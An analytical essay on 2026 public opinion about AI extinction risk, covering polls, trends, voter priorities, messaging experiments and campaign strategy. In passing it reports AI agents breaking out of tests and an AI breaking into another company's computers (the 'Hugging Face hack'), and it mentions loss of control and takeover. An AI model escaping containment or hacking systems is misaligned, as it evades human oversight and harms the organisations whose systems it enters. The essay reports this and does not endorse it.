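Several polling organisations questioned Americans that month:

- 13–15 September: POLITICO's poll of 2,064 adults asked how great a risk there was that advanced AI would destroy humanity. The Express Tribune reports that 17% called it "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate", or 63% in total. As Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds, 22% saw a very small risk or none.
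- 17–20 September: Ipsos asked 1,277 adults online, for Reuters, about AI's effect on society. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 39% called it negative and 11% positive. Slowing AI development would be a good thing according to 55%, and a bad thing according to 13%.
- Published on 18 September: CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.
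- 24–28 September: AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre, asked 2,140 members of a probability panel about the pace of AI development. In Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% chose "too fast", about a quarter "about right" and 8% "too slow".
- Published on 30 September: Quinnipiac University Poll found that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

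Landymore's word "terrified" goes too far. Of the 63% in the POLITICO poll, 26 points come from people who called the risk only moderate.

The AP-NORC question measures concern about extinction even less directly, because people have many reasons to think AI is moving too fast. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, who mentioned *The Terminator* but said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He and Hubinger could give the same answer to a poll question about the pace of AI.

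### Did answers to the same question change?

High numbers in September do not show that September raised them. For that, a pollster has to have asked the same question earlier.

The share of Ipsos respondents who said that AI was having a negative effect on society rose 3 points, from 36% in August to 39%. If both polls had a 3-point margin of error, the margin for the change is about 4.2 points, so the rise could easily be chance. Reuters calls the 39% a record, but Ipsos had been asking the question only since March.

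In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from its poll of 30 March. The July incident and Coxon's warning seem to have made little difference to this expectation. But the question is about daily life, and someone could become more afraid of extinction while still finding AI useful for writing emails.

The best evidence of a rise comes from YouGov's question about the end of the human race. In September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned. A rough national estimate is possible if liberals, moderates and conservatives each make up a third of the public. In 2023, 42% of liberals, 45% of conservatives and 46% of all Americans were concerned, which would put moderates at about 51%. If moderates had not changed by September 2026, the national figure would have been about 52% ((61 + 51 +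 44) ÷ 3). That is 7 points higher than in spring 2026, slightly more than the margin of error of about 5.7 points. This suggests that concern about extinction increased during 2026, though the estimate depends on a guess about moderates, and the rise could have begun before Coxon resigned.

Comparing different questions can make the change look larger. SmarterArticles says that belief "rose on cue" in September, citing an October 2025 poll in which 53% of 1,770 adults thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, and then the POLITICO poll. But the 2025 poll asked whether destruction was likely, while the POLITICO poll asked how great the risk was. Only 37% in the POLITICO poll called the risk significant or almost certain, and someone who sees a moderate risk could still say that destruction is unlikely.

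The same mistake can make concern seem to have fallen. YouGov (2026) found on 9–11 May, two months before the Hugging Face hack, that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. AP-NORC's figure in September was 64%. The share of Democrats was almost the same in both polls (77% and 76%), but the share of Republicans was 68% in YouGov's and 54% in AP-NORC's. Trump's dismissal of the danger might have reassured some Republicans. The gap could also come from the two organisations' different methods, since YouGov uses an opt-in panel. Most Americans thought AI was moving too fast well before Coxon asked for slower development.

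In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* likewise reports growing worry after the September warnings.

### Did the rise last?

In YouGov's polls, the increase in concern around spring 2023 did not last, and concern had fallen to 39% by April 2024. By then, however, the share of people who named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction had risen slightly, from 12% to 15%. People seem to have remembered the idea after they stopped worrying about it, though this is only one possible reading because the two series questioned different people.

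Some campaigners expected public receptiveness to fade again in 2026. On 25 July, Leong (2026) wrote in *What should the EA community be doing now* that the Hugging Face hack had made the public far more willing to listen, but warned fellow effective altruists that a similar opening after ChatGPT's launch had closed.

AP-NORC finished its interviews 20 days after Coxon resigned, which is too soon to show whether his warning had a lasting effect. If a 7-point rise faded by half, as effects did in the op-ed experiments by Coppock and his colleagues, 3.5 points would remain. A pollster who interviewed 1,000 people before and after could easily miss a change that small.

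It would be useful to repeat the question from Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% of whom thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. The interviews ended on 3 June, before the July incident, so the result is a baseline for later polls. Coxon's warning and the summer's incidents would be plausible causes of a rise to, say, 35% by early 2027. If the figure were still 27%, any effect they had on this belief would have been small or brief.

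### Is awareness spreading by itself?

Suppose that people learn about AI extinction only from one another. Early on, few people can pass on the idea, so it spreads slowly. It spreads fastest when half the population has heard it, and slows down again as the remaining newcomers become scarce. The simplest equation for this is

growth per month = r × p × (1 − p)

where p is the share of people who have the idea and r is how readily it passes from person to person. With r at 0.036, the share grows by 0.46 points a month when it is 15%, and by 0.76 points when it is 30%. The Existential Risk Observatory's awareness curve could therefore get steeper even if nothing about AI or the news had changed.

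To remove this effect, researchers can convert each share, p, to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). If the idea spreads steadily from person to person, the log-odds rise by the same amount, r, every month. Bursts of news would make them rise unevenly.

For the first two surveys, the log-odds are ln(0.07 ÷ 0.93) = −2.59 and ln(0.12 ÷ 0.88) = −1.99. The difference is about 0.59 over four months, or 0.149 a month. The margin of error for each monthly change is

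1.96 × √( 1/(n₁p₁(1 − p₁)) + 1/(n₂p₂(1 − p₂)) ) ÷ months between surveys

The last column of the table shows the shares that the best-fitting steady spread would produce, with r at 0.036.

| Survey | Share naming AI | Log-odds | Change per month | Margin of error | Share if spread were steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | −2.59 | | | 8.9% |
| April 2023 | 12% | −1.99 | 0.149 | ±0.137 | 10.2% |
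| April 2024 | 15% | −1.73 | 0.021 | ±0.038 | 14.9% |
| December 2025 | 24% | −1.15 | 0.029 | ±0.021 | 26.4% |
| August 2026 | 34% | −0.66 | 0.061 | ±0.045 | 32.4% |

The log-odds of concern rose steeply in early 2023, slowly until the end of 2025, and then about twice as fast. That looks more like a response to ChatGPT and the incidents of 2026 than like steady spread by word of mouth. But the five surveys have wide margins of error and can't rule out steady spread. Steady spread would produce shares within about two and a half points of every survey result, and chance alone would cause mismatches at least this large in roughly a quarter of such series.

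They can't confirm it either, because news coverage that grew steadily for four years would produce the same line. The next few surveys should be more informative. If the idea is spreading steadily, about 42% of participants should name AI in August 2027. If the summer's headlines caused the latest rise and then stop, the share should stay near 34% or fall. With 300 people per survey, sampling error could hide much of that difference, so the Observatory would do better to survey 1,000.

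Coxon's post did not contribute to the 2026 increase to 34% in the share of people who think of AI as an extinction risk. The Observatory had published that figure by late August, before he posted.

### Anger over data centres

Lichtenberg argues that Coxon's warning succeeded because people were already angry with the AI industry. When Hinton resigned in 2023, data centres were not a political issue. Three trackers found that public opinion turned against them in February and March 2026. By September at least 71% of Americans opposed having one built nearby, making data centres less popular than nuclear plants. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77% were worried about higher electricity prices. Over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction.

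This explains why opinion of AI had become more negative before the summer's warnings. Semafor reported in July that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was back up to 39% in the 2026 Bentley-Gallup survey. Worry about work was probably another cause. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed Americans in late June and found that young adults were growing warier of AI and were concerned that it would take jobs. Public anger also gave politicians a reason to repeat Coxon's warning.

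Data centres are a much weaker explanation for fear of extinction. Someone angry about an electricity bill has no reason to write "AI" when asked what could end the human race. In April 2023, before any backlash, Americans were already about as concerned about extinction as they were in spring 2026. Anger about data centres also crossed party lines, while concern about extinction rose among liberals but not conservatives.

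Anger can make people less likely to believe a warning. A commenter on Leong's post described Reddit users who hated data centres and would support almost any rule against them, but who thought anyone who believed in the Hugging Face hack had fallen for marketing. They saw claims that AI was dangerous as more boasting from an industry they disliked.

### Incidents and better AI

The summer's incidents are a better explanation for the rise in unprompted awareness. Awareness rose fastest after ChatGPT's launch and between December 2025 and August 2026, when AI agents were breaking out of tests. Most people in Engagious's August focus groups had not heard of the Hugging Face hack, but a 10-point rise requires only one person in ten to start naming AI. The news also reached some people who normally ignore the subject. Another reader of Leong's post said the hack was the first AI development his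 mother had heard of.

Improvements in AI probably affected public concern less than incidents did, perhaps because people notice an AI that breaks into another company's computers more than one that gets better at mathematics. Concern fell during the rapid progress of 2023 and 2024. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that the share of Americans who had never used AI tools had fallen from 33% to 27% in a year. Americans' trust in the information AI gave them had hardly changed.

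Incidents cannot explain why concern rose only on the left, because conservatives could read about the same hack. That difference between left and right would have to come from differences in whom people trust.

### Who copied whom

A cascade among the public would fit the gap between liberals and conservatives, because beliefs can spread within a group without spreading beyond it. The gap could also exist because liberals separately believed messengers whom conservatives distrust, and national polls can't distinguish the two explanations. An availability cascade is also possible, since people heard the warnings repeatedly in September. But Coxon and Hubinger also gave evidence about what people inside Anthropic believed, and a listener could reasonably take that into account without copying anyone. If repetition itself had a large effect within those weeks, the Ipsos figure should have moved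 by more than 3 points.

Lichtenberg notes that a cascade can make people seem to agree more than they do. Someone following the story on X in September could easily have concluded that the whole country had changed its mind, although general attitudes to AI had barely moved in a month.

The case for a cascade is strongest among executives and politicians. An AI company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, but it loses much less if they slow down too. Each chief executive therefore has a threshold, like the people in Granovetter's riot, for how many others must act first. Amodei went first, Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's first commitment, and Musk and Hassabis added their support. Politicians face a similar calculation, because a senator who warns of human extinction looks less eccentric once a senator from the other party has done so.

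These leaders also had other reasons to speak. All had seen the July incident and the employees' letter, and an election was less than two months away. But a threshold process would explain how they could change their public positions within a week without changing their minds about the danger. Axios notes that Amodei had been giving similar warnings for years.

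## Why belief in extinction risk rarely becomes a priority or an action

A few months before chief executives and senators changed their public positions on AI, few American voters ranked it among their main concerns. In Jain's poll of registered voters for The Argument, an American magazine, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

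| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Everyone else | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| All voters | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of the voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction put AI in their top two issues (2 ÷ 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 ÷ 73). The published figures are rounded, so the true gap could be as wide as seven points, or there could be none. At least 89% of those who thought extinction likely considered two other issues more important than AI.

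The poll's headline that these voters "don't care" goes too far. Someone who picks prices and health care as their two answers might put AI third. Many of the 27% may also have had no firm belief. If Dennis, the roofer, ticks "likely" after four seconds' thought, he has no conviction that could outweigh his concern about his grocery bill. Asking people how sure they were would help separate voters like Dennis from those who are convinced of the danger but still vote on something else.

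Jain thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. He compares it to abortion. Before Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was overturned in 2022, polls showed that ending it would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. The Argument's poll offers slight evidence that experience matters. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will make AI a priority.

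Everyday worry about AI was already low in April 2023, when 72% of respondents to a Rethink Priorities survey said they worried little or not at all. Rethink Priorities did not ask about other issues, so it is unclear whether that figure is unusually high. People may not think much about nuclear war day to day either. Respondents who thought extinction within 50 years more likely were also more likely to support a pause in AI research, but they could express that support in a survey without giving anything up.

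Issue rankings from after the September 2026 warnings are hard to find. In late November, Wiblin (2026) wrote in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia wanted more careful development, but that the issue "isn't yet extremely important to them". The remark about importance is his judgment rather than a poll result, and he works for 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to pursue careers in reducing AI risk.

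### What people say would make them act

Two experiments, both run by organisations that want to help campaigners, have compared extinction with other AI harms as a reason to act. Extinction came last in both.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* describes how the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand AI regulation, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the participant picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. A typical participant therefore saw messages about existential risk ten times (15 × 4 × 3 ÷ 18).

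Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk had the lowest average and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. This forced choice ranks the messages but doesn't measure how many people would act, because respondents have to call one of the four messages the least compelling whether all of them would persuade them to sign a petition or none would.

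With only three messages per theme, one clumsy sentence can also pull down a theme's average. This happened to mental health, where a line about an AI therapist that left its user doubting reality did very badly. The same could in principle have happened to existential risk, though Philip Trippenbach of Seismic and his co-authors found that the theme mattered more than the style of the message.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. It measured how willing people were to act after reading about different AI harms. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a forum post by a technology entrepreneur, gives some of the scores:

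| Harm | Willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The post doesn't explain how the Lab calculated these scores. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the most effective harm was set at 100 and the others were measured against it. The meaning of a 14 would then depend on what counts as zero. Suppose 30% of people who read about environmental harm would write to their MP, compared with 25% of people who read nothing. If zero means that nobody writes, a score of 14 means that about 4% of those who read about extinction would write (0.14 × 30). If zero means the 25% who would write anyway, it means nearly 26% (25 + 0.14 × 5). In the first case, reading about extinction would make people much less likely to write, while in the second, all the messages would have fairly similar results.

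More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the trial, so some people will act as well as answer survey questions. But the figure combines people who read about different harms, so it doesn't show whether those who read about extinction signed less often. That comparison would be better evidence than the index, because it would measure what people did.

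The Lab also found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were more willing to act on harms happening now and on harms to others they cared about. The link with anger may not be causal, since angry participants could already have been more politically active.

In its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where charitable projects seek donations, the Lab said it wanted to produce evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. A sceptic might point out that its funders include the Climate Emergency Fund and that environmental harm came first. The Lab registered the trial in advance, which limits how far its preferences could have shaped the analysis.

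The two experiments, run in different countries with different methods, produced different results on jobs. Messages about jobs came first in America, but in Britain they scored little more than half as much as messages about environmental harm, which Seismic didn't test. Seismic's focus groups also complicate its result. Participants cared a great deal about their jobs, but they rarely connected the threat with politics and tended to think retraining was their own responsibility.

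### Marches and data centres

Protest turnout seems to support the experiments. In February 2026, about 300 people came to a London protest held by PauseAI, an international group that campaigns against extinction risk. It was the group's largest protest so far. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a march to AI companies' offices in San Francisco the next month drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project did not go ahead. Over 800 American community groups were organising against data centres.

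This contrast, which the entrepreneur treats as the trial's result "written in behaviour", is between a march through London that takes an afternoon and a petition that takes a minute to sign. The Pennsylvania campaigners also had a much easier goal, because they wanted to stop one local project, whereas no single town or company can prevent the whole world from building dangerous AI. A fairer comparison would be between two petitions or two marches with equally achievable demands.

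Earlier AI protests were also "disparate and localized", according to an opinion piece by Social Change Lab in Waging Nonviolence (2025). One of its examples is the outrage over the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom a facial recognition system had misidentified. The piece credits this outrage with bans on the technology in cities such as San Francisco, but San Francisco passed its ban in 2019, the year before the arrest.

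### Did concern about losing control fall by half?

The entrepreneur also reports a Seismic Foundation finding that concern about loss of control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. If this were right, concern would have nearly halved during years of warnings about catastrophe.

The two figures probably come from surveys that aren't comparable. Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. One survey can't show a change over two years, so the 67% presumably comes from an earlier one. The post doesn't give that earlier survey's question or sample. Trippenbach and his co-authors, two of whom work for Seismic, wrote in November 2025 that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60% in various polls.

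YouGov's repeated question about the end of the human race is a better guide to the trend, at least for Americans. It showed a fall of only three points between April 2023 and June 2025, so campaigners have much less reason to think their warnings backfired.

Across the five countries in Seismic's survey, 60% of respondents were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Yet they ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. Trippenbach and his co-authors conclude that people see AI mainly as one part of a system that already makes their lives harder. This could explain why a parent who worries about her son's chatbot thinks of it as a children's issue and doesn't list AI as a political issue.

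### Four proposed explanations

Trippenbach and his co-authors offer three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail to move people to act. They admit that they are drawing on research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that it applies to AI.

**People avoid thinking about death.** According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message or hold more firmly to what they already believe. But messages about death often succeed. Trippenbach himself says that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, changed opinion and policy. He explains that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. If he is right, the problem with AI extinction is that it is unfamiliar, and fear of death has little to do with it. In Seismic's test, weapons of mass destruction did better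 than existential risk, and the focus groups talking about children kept returning to real teenage suicides.

**People underestimate exponential growth.** If an AI system can complete a one-hour task today, and the length of task it can complete doubles every four months, it will be able to complete a 512-hour task after three years, or nine doublings. Someone who expects it to gain one hour every four months would predict ten hours. Psychologists have found this mistake even among highly educated people who know about it. It could make the danger seem distant, which could explain why people feel no urgency. It explains less well the views of Jain's 25%, who already think AI will become powerful enough to kill everyone, unless they expect that to happen long after they are dead.

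**Nobody has experienced it.** People remember information better when they can relate it to their own lives, and no one has lived through an AI takeover. This explanation has the most support. Concrete messages did best in Seismic's test, and Engagious's focus groups took catastrophe more seriously after hearing about a real incident. *if trying to communicate about ai risks make it vivid* describes an experiment with short stories about AI, which suggests that AI follows the usual rules of risk communication. But a vivid story can make people concerned without leading them to act, for example by writing to a senator. The messages in Seismic's test also differed in how believable they were, so people may have preferred the ones about jobs because they think AI is more likely to take their job than to kill them.

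**People feel they can't do anything about it.** Wiblin thinks many people feel powerless, and offers them things to do. Rethink Priorities suggested in 2023 that people may worry more about job loss than extinction because job loss is something they can act on. The entrepreneur lists powerlessness as one of Trippenbach's three barriers, but it isn't one of them. Trippenbach argues that stories which move people to act need someone to rescue, and extinction leaves no survivors to root for.

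Maureen's brother doesn't worry about extinction because he feels powerless to prevent it. That would also explain why people fight data centres, which their town council can reject. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same warning about extinction and telling a random half about an upcoming vote that letters from constituents might influence. If many more people in that half wrote letters, campaigners would need to improve what they ask people to do more than how they describe the risk.

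### Should campaigners lead with extinction?

The entrepreneur's answer is no, at least when addressing the public. Public concern about a narrow issue can lead to broad rules. After the death of Molly Russell, a British teenager who had seen harmful content online, concern about children helped to produce the Online Safety Act, which Britain has since extended to AI chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that outrage over suicides linked to chatbots could similarly lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which would also help to prevent catastrophes. They concede that it could instead lead only to age limits on chatbots.

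Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* points to climate campaigners, who made a global problem tangible by linking it to traffic pollution. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, thinks AI safety needs a similar coalition because persuasion alone will never match the industry's money. He told Transformer that protests about jobs, surveillance and children would draw crowds in a way that talk of extinction could not.

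The commentator Anton Leicht thinks a popular movement on AI extinction risk would end up dropping the issue. He argues that the demands that draw people to a town hall, such as a halt to data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. He would rather protect credibility with experts and the public's vague support for regulation, which he considers the field's main assets. McCoy replies that Congress will pass laws on AI anyway, and that whoever has organised will shape them.

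Other critics object to using present harms to introduce people to extinction risk. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) complain that warnings from AI companies' leaders dominated discussion that September, when people should have been asking what AI was already doing to communities and their rights. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that individuals can worry about both present harms and catastrophe. But a campaign has a limited budget and can open with only one of them, so it has to choose. Engagious's compromise is to leave catastrophe until last.

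### The case for a committed few

All these arguments rest on the assumption that campaigners need large numbers of people. A movement may depend more on a few people who give it years, and they would barely change the result of a test of average willingness. Suppose 10,000 people read each of two messages. The figures are invented, with a signature counted as one minute and a volunteer as 200 hours a year.

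| | Signatures | Volunteers | Total hours in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message about jobs | 2,000 | 2 | 433 |
| Message about extinction | 300 | 10 | 2,005 |

The message about jobs gets far more signatures, but the one about extinction produces more than four times as much work. In a trial with 500 people per message, the extinction message would produce 0.5 volunteers on average, so the researchers would probably see none.

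John Sherman was a television producer in Baltimore who knew nothing about AI until he read Yudkowsky's 2023 essay in Time. He now runs a non-profit that warns the public about extinction. Trippenbach and his co-authors acknowledge that early warnings of mortal danger moved them too, but think that people like them are unusual. That is compatible with the case for a committed few, which requires only that some people respond as they and Sherman did. Yet Sherman wants campaigners to start with the issues of children and data centres, which he sees as "side roads" to the same destination.

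Intense commitment can also lead to violence. In April 2026, police arrested a 20-year-old man over a firebomb attack on Sam Altman's house. He had written online about existential risk and posted in the public chat of PauseAI, which condemned the attack.

Campaigners can also bypass public opinion, as ControlAI did when it won over British lawmakers with briefings about extinction. Even the entrepreneur, who thinks extinction is the wrong message for the public, calls this work critical. An hour with a legislator is long enough to make the whole argument, while a petition allows perhaps ten seconds. But a politician risks little by signing a campaign statement and more by voting against a powerful industry, and public pressure may be needed to make that vote worthwhile.

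### Is AI becoming a priority anyway?

In *Overton window shift amnesia*, Holly Elmore argues that critics underestimate how fast public opinion is changing. When she founded PauseAI US, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her that people might favour a pause but didn't consider it important. By June 2026, she writes, Americans ranked AI danger above abortion or guns. Around the same time, Mitt Romney, a former Republican presidential candidate, called extinction risk from AI "our highest and most urgent national priority". She thinks people forget how recently they held different views, as many did after same-sex marriage became accepted, so each change seems impossible until it happens.

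Elmore doesn't name the poll behind her comparison with abortion and guns. The comparison seems to conflict with the 6% in The Argument's poll, but both could be right. If most voters name prices, health care or immigration, abortion and guns might each get less than 6%. Voters might also rate AI as very important on a scale without putting it in their top two issues. Romney's view is good evidence that a mainstream politician can now talk about extinction, but weak evidence about what voters care about most.

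Other surveys from 2026 show that people care about AI, but not that they care about extinction in particular. GZERO Media (2026) reports on a Public First poll in several countries, in which loss of human control was among the most common fears about AI, along with job losses and misuse. *UK Compass*, based on a survey of 2,774 British adults, finds that views on AI increasingly affect how people vote. Someone who votes for stricter rules to protect her job would count towards that trend even if she dismisses the risk of extinction. To track extinction as a priority, pollsters would have to ask voters who choose AI as a top issue which of its dangers they had in mind.
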